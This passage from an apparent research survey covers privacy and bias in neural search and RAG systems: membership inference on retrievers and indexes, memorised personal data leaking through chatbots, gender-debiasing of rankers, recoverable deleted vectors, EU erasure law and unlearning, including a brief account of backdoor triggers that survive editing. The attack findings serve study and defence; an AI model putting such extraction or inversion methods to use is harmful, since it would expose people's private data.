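Song and Raghunathan tried membership inference on models trained with a similar loss on neighbouring sentences from books. Their attacks on word and sentence embeddings did up to about 30% better than random guessing, and the leakage was moderate and concentrated in uncommon training data. *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (2021) criticises these attacks for assuming that the attacker already has some data labelled as inside or outside the training set and, for word embeddings, knows which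 words were rare in the training text. It describes an attack that needs only text similar to the training data.

*When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) reports that membership inference also works on some image encoders trained with contrastive losses, the kind usually used to train retrievers. One method compares the vectors of several altered copies of an image, because their similarity differs between training images and new ones. The results are only indirect evidence about text retrievers.

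Bodea and colleagues list memorisation by the embedding model as a risk, but a literature search in late 2026 found no membership test on a retriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO or similar data. MS MARCO would suit a first test because its training queries are public, so researchers could check every guess about which queries the retriever was trained on. Memorisation would matter more in a retriever trained on a hospital's search logs.

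Such a test might succeed. Xion and Nejdl found that Contriever favoured whichever version of a document it had trained on, which may partly reflect memory of particular documents.

Membership inference can also target the index, and the evidence that this works is much stronger. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) distinguishes the two cases and presents an attack on the index. Yao and colleagues tested a later attack on unprotected RAG systems and found leakage rates of 28% for Enron emails and between 84% and nearly 100% for three other collections. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) presents attacks on systems that retrieve worked examples for the prompt. These can succeed even when the attacker has only a paraphrase of the text. Membership inference on an index can reveal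 that a clinic has a file on someone, but deleting the file from the index removes what the attack detects.

### Retrieved or memorised?

When a RAG system outputs a private phone number, the number may come from a retrieved passage, from earlier in the conversation or from the language model's weights. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate leakage from the weights. The experiment used three open language models whose pretraining text included the Enron emails, along with 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers extracted from those emails.

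They built the index from Wikipedia passages and scanned the whole source collection to confirm that it contained none of these details. They also ignored any detail the model produced that was already in its input. This second check removed 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks in the main experiment, nearly all of them addresses copied from the attacker's own prompt. Without it, they would have greatly overstated how much the models had memorised.

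The table shows the average number of new details that a model disclosed in a ten-turn conversation.

| Model | History cleared, no retrieval | History cleared, retrieval | History kept, no retrieval | History kept, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the conversation after every turn, but only by 26% to 38% when it kept the history. Keeping just one previous turn raised disclosure to about the full-history level. Clearing the history after every turn would therefore protect people better, but the chatbot could no longer follow a conversation.

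The protection depended little on the content of the retrieved passages. When Khaderi and colleagues cleared the history and inserted random Wikipedia passages of the same length, they got 91% to 99.5% of the same reduction. Extra text of almost any kind seems to make these models less likely to produce memorised details, so the result doesn't show that an index containing private data is safe.

Some of the disclosed addresses may be guesses. Many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a dot and a surname, so a model can build a real one from a name in the conversation. With retrieval and full history, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have been guessed this way. When all such addresses were excluded, keeping the history still multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.4.

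An attacker would also struggle to tell real details from invented ones, because only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses that the models produced were on the Enron list. The three models are older and lack chat training, so these rates may not apply to current assistants. The experiment measured only what the language models had memorized, not what the retriever, BGE-large, had retained in its weights.

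## Training methods that reduce bias

Developers can try to reduce a learned preference by changing the training examples, the loss or the weights of the finished model. Most published methods address gender bias in rankers trained on MS MARCO. Researchers usually test these methods on two sets of gender-neutral queries: the 1,765 from the 2020 experiment, and the 215 for which skewed results could reinforce stereotypes. They mostly score the results with Average Rank Bias, which measures how much more male than female vocabulary the results contain, and NFaiRR, which is higher for more neutral results.

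### Choosing the training examples

The simplest method changes only which passages serve as negatives. Trainers normally pick negatives at random from passages that BM25 ranks highly but nobody has labelled relevant. *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts these passages by how gendered their vocabulary is and takes a share of the negatives from the top of the list. A parameter, λ, sets the share. With 20 negatives per query and λ = 0.6, 12 are the most gendered passages and the other 8 are random. This makes gendered words more common among the negatives, so the reranker learns to give lower scores to passages that contain them.

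For BERT-Base on the 1,765 queries, NFaiRR rose from 0.776 to 0.867, but Average Rank Bias fell by only 10%, from 0.096 to 0.086 with Boolean magnitudes. The reranker returned fewer gendered passages, but most of the gap in favour of male words remained, probably because the method penalises passages about either gender. MRR@10 fell from 0.349 to 0.327 on these queries and from 0.369 to 0.358 on MS MARCO's general development queries, where the loss became statistically significant only when λ was above 0.6.

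In a poster with the same title, Arabzadeh, Bagheri and colleagues give an example for the query "is a supervisor considered a manager?" The ordinary reranker's top three included a passage that calls a supervisor "he" and defines a manager as someone who "manages men". After the change in negatives, this passage dropped to 22nd. The two passages that stayed at the top are about whether managers and supervisors count as employers under a law on agricultural workers. The demoted passage explains what supervisors and managers do, so it may have been the better answer.

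Changing the relevance labels addresses a different problem, the lower accuracy of searches about women. When Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues retrained a ranker on labels that matched male and female queries equally closely, the accuracy gap narrowed. Deleting gendered words looks less promising, since rankings became no fairer when Rekabsaz and colleagues tried it on queries and passages in a pilot study. The remaining words may still reveal gender, as they do in biographies.

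*Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias* (2026) describes a method that needs no gender labels for training. It assumes that biased examples tend to be harder to learn and therefore have a higher loss. Each training example gets a weight:

weight = 1 − strength × rescaled loss

The rescaled loss runs from 0 for the easiest example in a batch to 1 for the hardest. At a strength of 0.5, the hardest example counts half as much as the easiest. The strength falls steadily to zero, so all examples count equally by the end of training.

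On the 215 queries, the self-paced method returned passages with a more even balance of male and female words than negative sampling did, with an Average Rank Bias of 0.007 against 0.078. It also had a higher MRR@10, 0.208 against 0.182. But negative sampling returned more neutral passages, with an NFaiRR of 0.909 against 0.880, and did better on a measure based on the word-counting program LIWC.

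It is unclear why the self-paced method works. The paper offers a proof that the difference in loss between examples about women and examples about men can only shrink during training. But giving hard examples less weight slows learning on them, so if the examples about women are harder, the method should at first close the gap more slowly than ordinary training. The formula in the proof also implies that training with equal weights leaves the gap unchanged, which is not true in general.

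*Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, 2025) describes a related method that does use gender scores. Training starts with gender-neutral examples and gradually adds more biased ones.

### Changing the loss

AdvBert, the reranker that Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses adversarial training. BERT reads a query and a passage together and outputs one vector. One small network turns this vector into a relevance score. Another, the adversary, predicts from the same vector whether the text is gendered. The total loss has two parts:

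loss = relevance loss + adversary's loss

The adversary is trained as usual to improve its predictions. A gradient-reversal layer between the adversary and BERT multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches BERT. (This λ is unrelated to the one in negative sampling.) The reversed gradient changes BERT's weights in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse, while the relevance loss trains BERT to keep whatever helps with ranking. A larger λ puts more emphasis on removing gender information.

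About 79% of the training examples were non-gendered, and the adversary did not learn to recognise the gendered ones. Rekabsaz and colleagues therefore trained it on equal numbers of each. They started with a trained reranker, trained only the adversary at first, and then trained both together. Because adversarial training is erratic, they saved 20 versions of the model for each value of λ and chose among them using a score that combined NFaiRR and nDCG.

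With BERT-Mini, a four-layer model, one version raised NFaiRR on the 215 queries from 0.854 to 0.900 and lowered MRR only from 0.216 to 0.215. The most neutral version reached an NFaiRR of 0.931, but its MRR was 0.160, about a quarter below the original.

The loss can also penalise gendered passages directly. SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*, started from a common ranking loss that requires the positive to outscore the negative by a fixed margin, and added the negative's bias score, b:

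loss = max(0, margin − positive's score + negative's score + b)

Suppose the margin is 1, the positive scores 3 and the negative scores 1.8. For a neutral negative, the loss is 0 and the weights do not change. If the negative has a bias score of 0.5, the loss is 0.3, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart until they differ by 1.5.

The penalty does not apply to passages labelled relevant. MS MARCO has an average of only 1.06 such passages per query, so penalising a gendered one could leave the model with no good example of a relevant answer.

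SeyedSalehi and colleagues tested five backbones. On the 1,765 queries, Average Rank Bias with Boolean magnitudes fell by between 1% and 14%, and MRR@10 changed by between −4% and +3%. On the 215 queries, bias fell by between 19% and 94%, but the starting values were close to zero. The 94% reduction, for example, was from 0.008 to almost 0.

In *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained a dense retriever with a penalty that grows when relevant passages about men outrank non-relevant ones more reliably than relevant passages about women do, or the reverse. They tried one version that compares individual training examples and another that compares group averages and accounts for their variance.

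The results, averaged over ten runs, were mixed. With a two-layer BERT, comparing group averages raised MRR from 0.164 to 0.170 and reduced the disparity from 0.005 to 0.001. Comparing individual examples lowered recall by a third and increased the disparity to 0.034. With BERT-Mini, comparing individual examples reduced the disparity from 0.043 to 0.034 but doubled Rank Bias in the top five, which shows that a penalty for one kind of bias can make another worse.

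*Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (2022) introduced neutrality regularisation, which penalises passages that score highly but are not neutral. The method scores a large set of candidates for a query together and changes only the dense retriever's query encoder, so an operator could keep the document vectors already in the index. The paper reports less bias than adversarial training at the same relevance, and finer control over the strength of the correction.

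Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, compared the two approaches on the 215 queries. Neutrality regularisation reached an NFaiRR of 0.920 with an nDCG@10 of 0.25, while AdvBert reached 0.91 with an nDCG@10 of 0.21. The methods used different backbones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function. Heuss and colleagues also found that the effect of changing AdvBert's λ was hard to predict.

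Seyedsalehi's thesis proposes splitting the vector into a gender part and a content part, and ranking with only the content part. It reports less bias with no loss of accuracy. But in the self-paced study's comparison, this method had the highest Average Rank Bias of the six tested, 0.263 on the 215 queries.

### Adjusting a trained model

The one-sided fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues applied to the embedding model GTE-base can also serve as a remedy. To preserve the model's general accuracy, they either trained only its last one to four linear layers or averaged the original and fine-tuned models:

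new weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

At λ = 0.3, each weight is 70% of the original value plus 30% of the fine-tuned one.

Light changes of this kind were enough to make the retriever favour passages about women, which offset the language models' lean towards men. The versions that gave neutral answers with the three Llama models scored between 0.519 and 0.528 nDCG@1 on the BEIR test collections, compared with 0.526 for the original retriever. For political bias, the scores were lower, at 0.481 to 0.513.

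Such a retriever would be a poor choice for a search engine that shows results directly to people, since it replaces a skew towards men with one towards women. The retriever also has to match the language model, so an operator who switches models would need to test again. The retrieved passages affected some language models so little that no version of the retriever could make their answers neutral.

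Activation steering changes a model's internal values during a search without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues calculated the average difference between a dense retriever's internal values for male and female versions of the same text. They multiplied this difference by a number between −5 and 5 and added the result to the retriever's internal values as it encoded a document.

The effect of steering depended on where in the model it was applied. At the word vectors, before the first layer, steering in either direction brought the scores of the male and female versions closer together. That could be useful, but the change might only be adding noise that hides the difference. At the late attention heads that carry gender information, steering shifted the preference towards women with a positive multiplier and towards men with a negative one.

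The test used only 100 documents and did not measure ranking quality, which steering could reduce because the same heads also respond to query words. Steering takes much less compute than retraining, but there is no evidence yet that it works in a real search system.

### The cost in relevance

Several of these papers report that their method reduces bias while keeping ranking quality comparable. The table gives the main results.

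| Method | Ranker and test queries | Bias | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling | BERT-Base, 1,765 | NFaiRR 0.776 → 0.867 | MRR@10 0.349 → 0.327 |
| Negative sampling | BERT-Mini, 215 | NFaiRR 0.874 → 0.968 | MRR@10 0.205 → 0.200 |
| Self-paced training | Small BERT, 1,765 | NFaiRR 0.779 afterwards | MRR@10 0.288 afterwards |
| AdvBert, moderate version | BERT-Mini, 215 | NFaiRR 0.854 → 0.900 | MRR 0.216 → 0.215 |
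| AdvBert, most neutral version | BERT-Mini, 215 | NFaiRR 0.854 → 0.931 | MRR 0.216 → 0.160 |
| Bias-aware loss | BERT-Mini, 1,765 | Average Rank Bias 0.051 → 0.049 | MRR@10 0.288 → 0.276 |
| In-batch balancing (group averages) | Dense BERT-Mini, 126 | Disparity 0.043 → 0.000 | MRR 0.205 → 0.193 |
| Neutrality regularisation | Dense retriever, 215 | NFaiRR 0.920 afterwards | nDCG@10 0.25 afterwards |
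| Reverse fine-tuning | GTE-base, 145 for bias, BEIR for quality | Embedder bias −0.25 → +0.32 to +0.38 | nDCG@1 0.526 → 0.519 to 0.528 |

Readers cannot rank the methods from these rows because the test sets, rankers and measures differ. Even results for the same method vary between papers. For AdvBert's top ten on the 215 queries, Bigdeli and colleagues report an Average Rank Bias of 0.024 with a two-layer BERT, and SeyedSalehi and colleagues report 0.008. The self-paced study reports 0.111 for AdvBert. It also reports a lower MRR for neutrality regularisation over the top 20 results than over the top ten. This is impossible for the same ranking, so the study's comparison with neutrality regularisation is unreliable.

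Ranking quality described as "comparable" can still be noticeably lower. With negative sampling, MRR@10 on the 1,765 queries fell by 6.5% to 7.6% across three backbones. Rekabsaz and colleagues found no significant loss in a version of AdvBert whose MRR was 11% lower (0.167 instead of 0.188), but with only 215 queries, a real loss of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Small test sets can also produce apparent gains. The bias-aware loss raised MRR@10 for a two-layer BERT from 0.173 to 0.190 on the 215 queries. Moving the relevant passage from outside the top ten to first place for four queries would be enough to produce that gain. Results can vary between training runs, and Li and colleagues are unusual in averaging several runs.

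Incomplete labels may exaggerate the loss in ranking quality. If two passages answer a query equally well but only the gendered one has a relevance label, ranking the neutral one first lowers MRR without making the results less useful. AdvBert's rankings show signs of this conflict. Moving the labelled passages to the top lowered the NFaiRR of its most neutral versions by 0.008 and 0.014, but slightly raised that of ordinary BERT rerankers. AdvBert had therefore ranked the labelled passages below more neutral ones. Some of these neutral passages may have been good answers, but finding out how many would require new relevance judgements.

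Retraining may also be unnecessary. Heuss and colleagues left a BERT-Mini reranker unchanged and adjusted its scores within their estimated uncertainty, raising the scores of neutral passages and lowering the others. For example, if a gendered passage scores 2.1 and a neutral one 2.0, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, adjusting both scores by one unit of uncertainty ranks the neutral passage first. With a larger adjustment, NFaiRR on the 215 queries rose from 0.858 to 0.938, while nDCG@10 fell from 0.26 to 0.25. This was a better trade-off than with either AdvBert or neutrality regularisation.

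The approach does need a neutrality score for every candidate passage at search time, which retrained rankers do not need. It also promotes passages using the same neutrality scores that NFaiRR uses, so part of its advantage may come from optimising for that metric. Still, any new training method should have to beat this baseline.

The results suggest that modest reductions in bias often lower retrieval quality only slightly, and that larger reductions usually lower it more.

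### When gender matters to the query

Nearly all these tests use gender-neutral queries, where ignoring gender should do the least harm. Chen and colleagues point out that documents about women should come first for queries about pregnancy or ovarian cancer. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender information from a retriever's vectors, the retriever became less accurate only on questions about men or women. A test that used only neutral queries would have missed this loss.

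Negative sampling creates a similar risk because it applies to every training query, including those about women. AdvBert's adversary treats a query and passage as one text, so its training signal pushes BERT to discard gender even when the query specifies it. A safer design might apply the correction only to neutral queries. The developer would then need a classifier to identify them, and queries where gender matters would still get the correction if the classifier mislabeled them as neutral.

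Some queries do not fit either category. One example in Seyedsalehi's thesis, "what body fat percentage is healthy", contains no gendered words, but the healthy range is different for women and men, so a good answer gives both. NFaiRR would give a perfect score to a passage that mentions women and men equally often, but also to one that gives a single range and mentions neither. A passage only about women would usually score zero, although it could be what a woman searching for this needs.

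Neutrality could instead mean that a ranker treats two equally useful passages alike, whichever gender they mention, if any. This definition would allow gendered passages when they help answer the question. It is harder to measure because someone has to judge usefulness, and Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open how much gender sensitivity is acceptable.

Few of these methods go beyond two genders. Rekabsaz and colleagues acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a practical simplification that doesn't represent everyone. Their neutrality formula can handle any number of groups, each with its own target share, but it needs words that reliably identify each group. "They" is a poor marker of non-binary people because it usually refers to several people or to someone of unspecified gender. Suitable test queries are also scarce. Li and colleagues report that the 2020 annotations labelled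 1,202 queries as male, 742 as female and only 41 as involving other or multiple genders.

Even less evidence exists outside English, since the main tests all use English queries. Translating the word lists would not be enough. *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank* (2025) gives the example of "nurse", which is neutral in English, while the German word "Krankenschwester" refers only to female nurses. A German ranker could learn to demote ordinary pages about an occupation just because the usual word for it is gendered. Self-paced training does not use word lists, but testing whether it works in another language would still require a suitable definition of neutrality.

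## Removing documents and personal data after training

Deleting a page from a search index stops searches from returning it, which resolves most complaints about search results. But the ranker's weights stay the same, the database may still hold the page's vector, and anyone who downloaded the training dataset still has the text.

### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Vector databases often hide a deleted record without erasing it. Many use an HNSW index, a graph in which each vector links to its nearest neighbours and a search moves along the links. Removing a vector would break paths that other searches use, so the database marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of search results.

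Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 of them in the normal way. Queries no longer returned the deleted texts, but the researchers could still read all 500 vectors from the index file. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. The files of a third system, Weaviate, grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which suggests that it keeps the vectors too.

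The inversion method vec2text recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted vectors of 98 biographies of living people. Some of these may have been lucky guesses. In a stricter test, the researchers chose 50 deleted records with names and places that appeared in no remaining record, and recovered such details from nine. Intensive-care notes were almost unrecoverable.

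One proposed way to make deleted vectors unreadable is to encrypt them and destroy the key on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and ordinary deletion from SQLite, a common small database, can leave the key readable on disk. Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents also removes the old vectors, but not those in back-ups.

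### Delisting and erasure in EU law

Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, complained that Google's results for his name linked to a newspaper's 1998 notices of a property auction to recover his debts. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his case that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the request, for example when the person has a role in public life.

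Delisting is narrower than deletion, because the auction notice can stay in the index and appear for other queries, such as one about the property. A search engine can therefore comply by keeping a list of blocked name and page pairs, whatever ranker it uses.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later established a broader right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, including unlawful processing and withdrawn consent, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and some scientific research. Authorities questioned 764 organisations and rated their overall compliance as average. Many had trouble deleting data from back-ups, and some organisations anonymised records badly instead of deleting them.

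The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a trained model may not be anonymous even though it contains only numbers, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data through queries. Authorities decide this case by case.

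Retrievers and rerankers cannot output their training text, but the EDPB also lists membership inference as a way to extract information from a model. A developer who claims a ranker is anonymous would therefore need evidence about membership inference too.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The EDPB also suggests voluntary safeguards, such as waiting between collecting a dataset and training on it to give people time to object. It mentions unlearning only as something developers might assess when a person reports that a model has memorised their data.

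### Unlearning for rankers

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. *Neural Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) defined the task for rankers. The ranker has to forget every labelled query-document pair that contains a chosen document (document removal) or a chosen query (query removal).

The remaining pairs are "entangled" if they share a query or a document with a forgotten pair, and "disjoint" otherwise. For example, two travel writers may each have an itinerary that answers a query about a week in London. If one writer withdraws an itinerary, the ranker has to forget the pair made up of that itinerary and the query, and still rank the other itinerary well for the same query.

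Standard unlearning methods come from classification, where a model outputs a probability for each class. One method trains the model to match an untrained model's outputs on the examples to be forgotten, because an untrained classifier's predictions about them are uninformative. A ranker's scores, however, have no fixed scale. A score of 30 might put a document at the top of the trained model's list but at the bottom of the untrained model's, so copying the untrained model's scores could even raise the document's rank. Other methods reverse the original training steps or train on deliberately wrong labels, which also damages what the ranker has learned about other queries and documents.

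Hou and colleagues' own method, contrastive and consistent loss (CoCoL), starts from the trained ranker and alternates between two kinds of update. The contrastive update takes one forgotten pair and one pair entangled with it:

loss = max(0, (f − m)/(f + m)) + |e₀ − e|/(e₀ + e)

Here f is the current score of the forgotten pair, and m is the lowest score that the original ranker gave any document for that query. The entangled pair's score was e₀ in the original ranker and is now e. If f is 8 and m is 2, the first term is 6/10, or 0.6, and it reaches zero when f falls to 2. If the entangled pair's score has fallen from 9 to 7, the second term adds 2/16, or 0.125, and training raises that score again. The fractions make sense only for positive scores. The consistent update uses the same kind of fraction to keep the scores of disjoint pairs from changing.

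Training stops when the MRR for the forgotten data drops to a chosen target. The table shows results for a BERT cross-encoder on MS MARCO after removing queries that accounted for 25% of the relevant pairs.

| Method | MRR, forgotten | MRR, entangled | MRR, disjoint | MRR, new test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the queries | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Further training on the remaining pairs | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
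| Reversed training steps | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Imitating an untrained model | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Wrong labels | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CoCoL | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

CoCoL lowered the rankings for the forgotten queries and did little damage elsewhere. Training on wrong labels ruined the ranker. When Hou and colleagues left out the entangled term, performance fell on all the remaining data.

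The retraining row makes CoCoL's success harder to interpret. A ranker that had never trained on the removed queries still reached an MRR of 0.65 on them, probably because their relevant passages remained in the training data with other queries. CoCoL scored well below that, at 0.42. The researchers chose this target so that the ranker would do no better on forgotten queries than on new ones. But if the aim is to match a ranker that never trained on the data, CoCoL overshoots and suppresses results that such a ranker would have returned.

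Retraining the cross-encoder without the documents gave a similar result. The model still ranked them highly, with an MRR of 0.64, because they still matched the queries. Retraining therefore does not stop a search engine from returning a page that is still in its index.

Hou and colleagues also want unlearning to remove outdated answers, such as a list of current EU members that includes the United Kingdom. The goal there is to suppress the old page, which an operator can do more easily and reliably by deleting or updating it in the index.

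### Putting a substitute in the gap

A follow-up paper, *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024), addresses a side effect of removal known as the Streisand effect. If a familiar result disappears and leaves a gap, users may suspect a deletion and look for the missing page. Moving the next result up fills the gap but may promote a poor or misleading page. Corrective unranking instead trains the ranker to put a chosen substitute in the forgotten document's place.

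The method, corrective unranking distillation (CuRD), uses the original ranker's scores as targets. Suppose it scored the forgotten document at 9, the substitute at 2 and the worst of a few sampled non-relevant documents at 1. One part of the loss pushes the forgotten document down to 1, and another raises the substitute to 9. A third part keeps the scores of the remaining relevant documents from falling and those of the sampled non-relevant ones from rising. Each part drops to zero once its target is met, so training does not push scores further than necessary.

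Hou and colleagues tested CuRD on four rankers and two datasets, including MS MARCO, and had each ranker forget 10% of the relevant pairs. The forgotten documents' average MRR fell to 0.07 for query removal and 0.04 for document removal. On new test queries, MRR was 0.46, compared with 0.47 after retraining. A correction score, which is 1 when every substitute takes the old document's rank, averaged 0.95 for query removal and 0.93 for document removal.

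The substitutes, however, were random documents that nobody had labelled relevant to the query, so a high correction score means the ranker put an arbitrary document near the top. The experiment shows that CuRD can control rankings precisely, but not that searchers would find the substitutes useful. Someone would have to choose a good replacement for every removed document, and there may be no suitable one for a private person's medical history.

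Noticeable gaps are also less common than the example suggests. A web search engine has thousands of candidates and always fills a removed document's place, so only someone who remembers the old results would notice the change. Gaps are more likely in a small collection, where a query may have only two or three good answers. Hiding removals also makes unjustified ones harder to discover.

### Forgetting a user's clicks

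In federated online learning to rank, each device trains a ranker on its own user's searches and clicks, then sends only the weight changes to a central server, which combines them into one ranker. Users who leave may want their contribution removed from it.

*How to Forget Clients in Federated Online Learning to Rank?* (2024) was the first study of how to remove a departing user's influence from a ranker trained across users' devices. Its method stores each device's past updates and uses them to reconstruct the ranker without that user, in fewer steps than full retraining. In the test, the departing user sent harmful updates, so any remaining influence would be easy to detect. Search quality recovered to about the level of a ranker that had never included that user. *Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025) reproduced five general unlearning strategies in the same setting.

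A drawback is that the server has to store the updates derived from each person's searches in case that person later asks to have them removed. Harmful updates are easier to detect than one ordinary user's clicks, so passing this test does not show that every trace of a typical user is gone.

### What a test of forgetting can prove

Both of Hou and colleagues' studies measure forgetting by rank. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no test of a model's outputs can show that data is gone. For any model that passes such a test, they can construct another with identical outputs that still contains everything the original model had learned, stored in a hidden layer whose connections to the output have zero weight. Membership inference based on queries has the same limit. In a reranker, a change to the last layer could lower a document's score while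 leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

They trained image classifiers with a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer, and assumed that the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned training images. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without the known images left it at 76% to 100%, because the other poisoned images were still in the data. However, the edited model's outputs did not show that the trigger was still present in earlier layers, and it worked again after one to ten further training steps.

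*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can bring back text it was trained to forget, even when the data does not overlap with that text. Search companies that keep training their rankers on new clicks could undo unlearning in the same way.

Direct questions can also overstate how much information has been removed. In *ShadowBench* (2026), one method cut the overlap between a Qwen model's answers and the facts it was meant to forget from 0.31 to 0.11 when the question named the person or thing. On an indirect test, the model's accuracy was still 65%, down from 100%. The equivalent check for a ranker would be to reword the removed query. A ranker that no longer returns a page for "Jane Smith bankruptcy" might still return it for "J. Smith insolvency".

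A very low score is not good evidence of forgetting either. *LoTUS* (2025), a study of image classifiers, warns that extremely wrong answers on forgotten images can make those images stand out to an attacker. A page that matches a query word for word but always ranks last would look just as suspicious.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares each layer of the unlearned model with the same layer in several models retrained without the deleted data. If a simple classifier can find more about the deleted data in the unlearned model than in the retrained ones, the method has only hidden that data, and if it finds less, the method has removed too much. The test requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so it is better suited to checking a method once than to checking every deletion request.

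### Cost and assurance

Deletion methods differ in what they guarantee. Exact deletion produces the same model as retraining without the deleted data, or the same distribution of models when training is random. Certified deletion guarantees a model that is statistically close to a retrained one. Heuristic methods, such as CoCoL and CuRD, offer no guarantee.

| Action | Cost | Effect on search results | Effect on the ranker's weights |
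|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a page for one name | Very low | Page no longer appears for that name | None |
| Deleting a page from the index | Very low | Page no longer appears | None |
| Unlearning with CuRD | About 46% of retraining time | Page usually ranks low | Unproven |
| Retraining without the data | Full training run | Page can still rank high | Removes the influence of that training data |

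Unlearning does not reliably save time over retraining. Hou and colleagues found that CoCoL took less time than retraining for moderate targets, but more time on most tasks when the target was half of the retrained model's test score. In their follow-up, a version of CoCoL adapted to use substitutes was slower than retraining on average.

Exact deletion can take little computation for simple models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the features fixed and used a formula to calculate the final layer from sums over the training data. To delete an example, they subtracted its share from the sums and recalculated the layer. All 2,400 deletions they tested matched retraining up to rounding error. The same method might work for a ranker with a similar final layer on top of fixed document vectors, but the guarantee of exact deletion would not cover the model that produced the vectors.

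Even exact deletion can expose the person who asked for it. An attacker who compared models from before and after a deletion could identify the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company that publishes successive versions of a ranker could expose people in this way.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains that retraining offers more assurance because developers can delete an example from a dataset and train a new model, but can't locate and delete that example in a trained model's weights. For a ranker, everything that the training starts from must also be new. Some of a deleted page's influence may survive if the backbone's pretraining text contained the same page, or if the new retriever learns from an old reranker's scores.

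For most removal requests, it is sensible to delete the page from the index immediately, erase its vector, remove it from the training dataset and leave the model's weights unchanged until the next scheduled retraining. Unlearning could help in the meantime if a ranker is shown to reveal something about a person, but there is little evidence that rankers do this.

### Copies already downloaded

The image-text dataset CommonPool and its related sets had 2.2 million downloads by the time Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool. Hugging Face, which distributes it, offers a tool that lets people search for their data and ask for its removal. But people must first know or suspect that their data is there, and the tool cannot remove data from copies already downloaded.

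Correcting a dataset can be slow, as it was with CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B. Its developers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, companies had used LAION-5B to train well-known image generators. When someone found their own medical records in the dataset, one of its developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

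When a dataset consists of links to images, taking down an image stops later users from downloading it from that address. MS MARCO and similar text collections contain the passages themselves, so taking down the original page doesn't change the dataset. A literature search in late 2026 found no published takedown policy for MS MARCO or any other major retrieval collection.

A host could publish a list of withdrawn passages and require users to delete them, but the list would show anyone who kept an old copy where to find the most sensitive passages. Redacting personal data before release avoids this problem, at least for the details it catches.

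## Checks on a deployed search system

Many operators download a finished retriever and reranker and cannot change what those models have learned, but they can check each search while it runs. A check can act on the query, the candidate pages, their order or the text that a language model receives. User reports can then reveal some of what these checks missed.

### From the query to the answer

A classifier can check the query before the search begins. It processes a few words once per search, so it adds little delay, and its output can set how strict the later checks are. Google adjusts its results to the query in a similar way. According to Google's *Helping families search safer online*, its ranking algorithms limit pornography when users aren't searching for it, even if they have turned off the explicit-content filter.

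The words of a query rarely reveal its purpose. A woman's name followed by "address" could come from a stalker or from an old friend sending a wedding invitation. A query check also misses harmful pages that match harmless questions, such as dangerous advice that matches a question about burns. If the system refuses a harmless query, the searcher loses the whole list of results.

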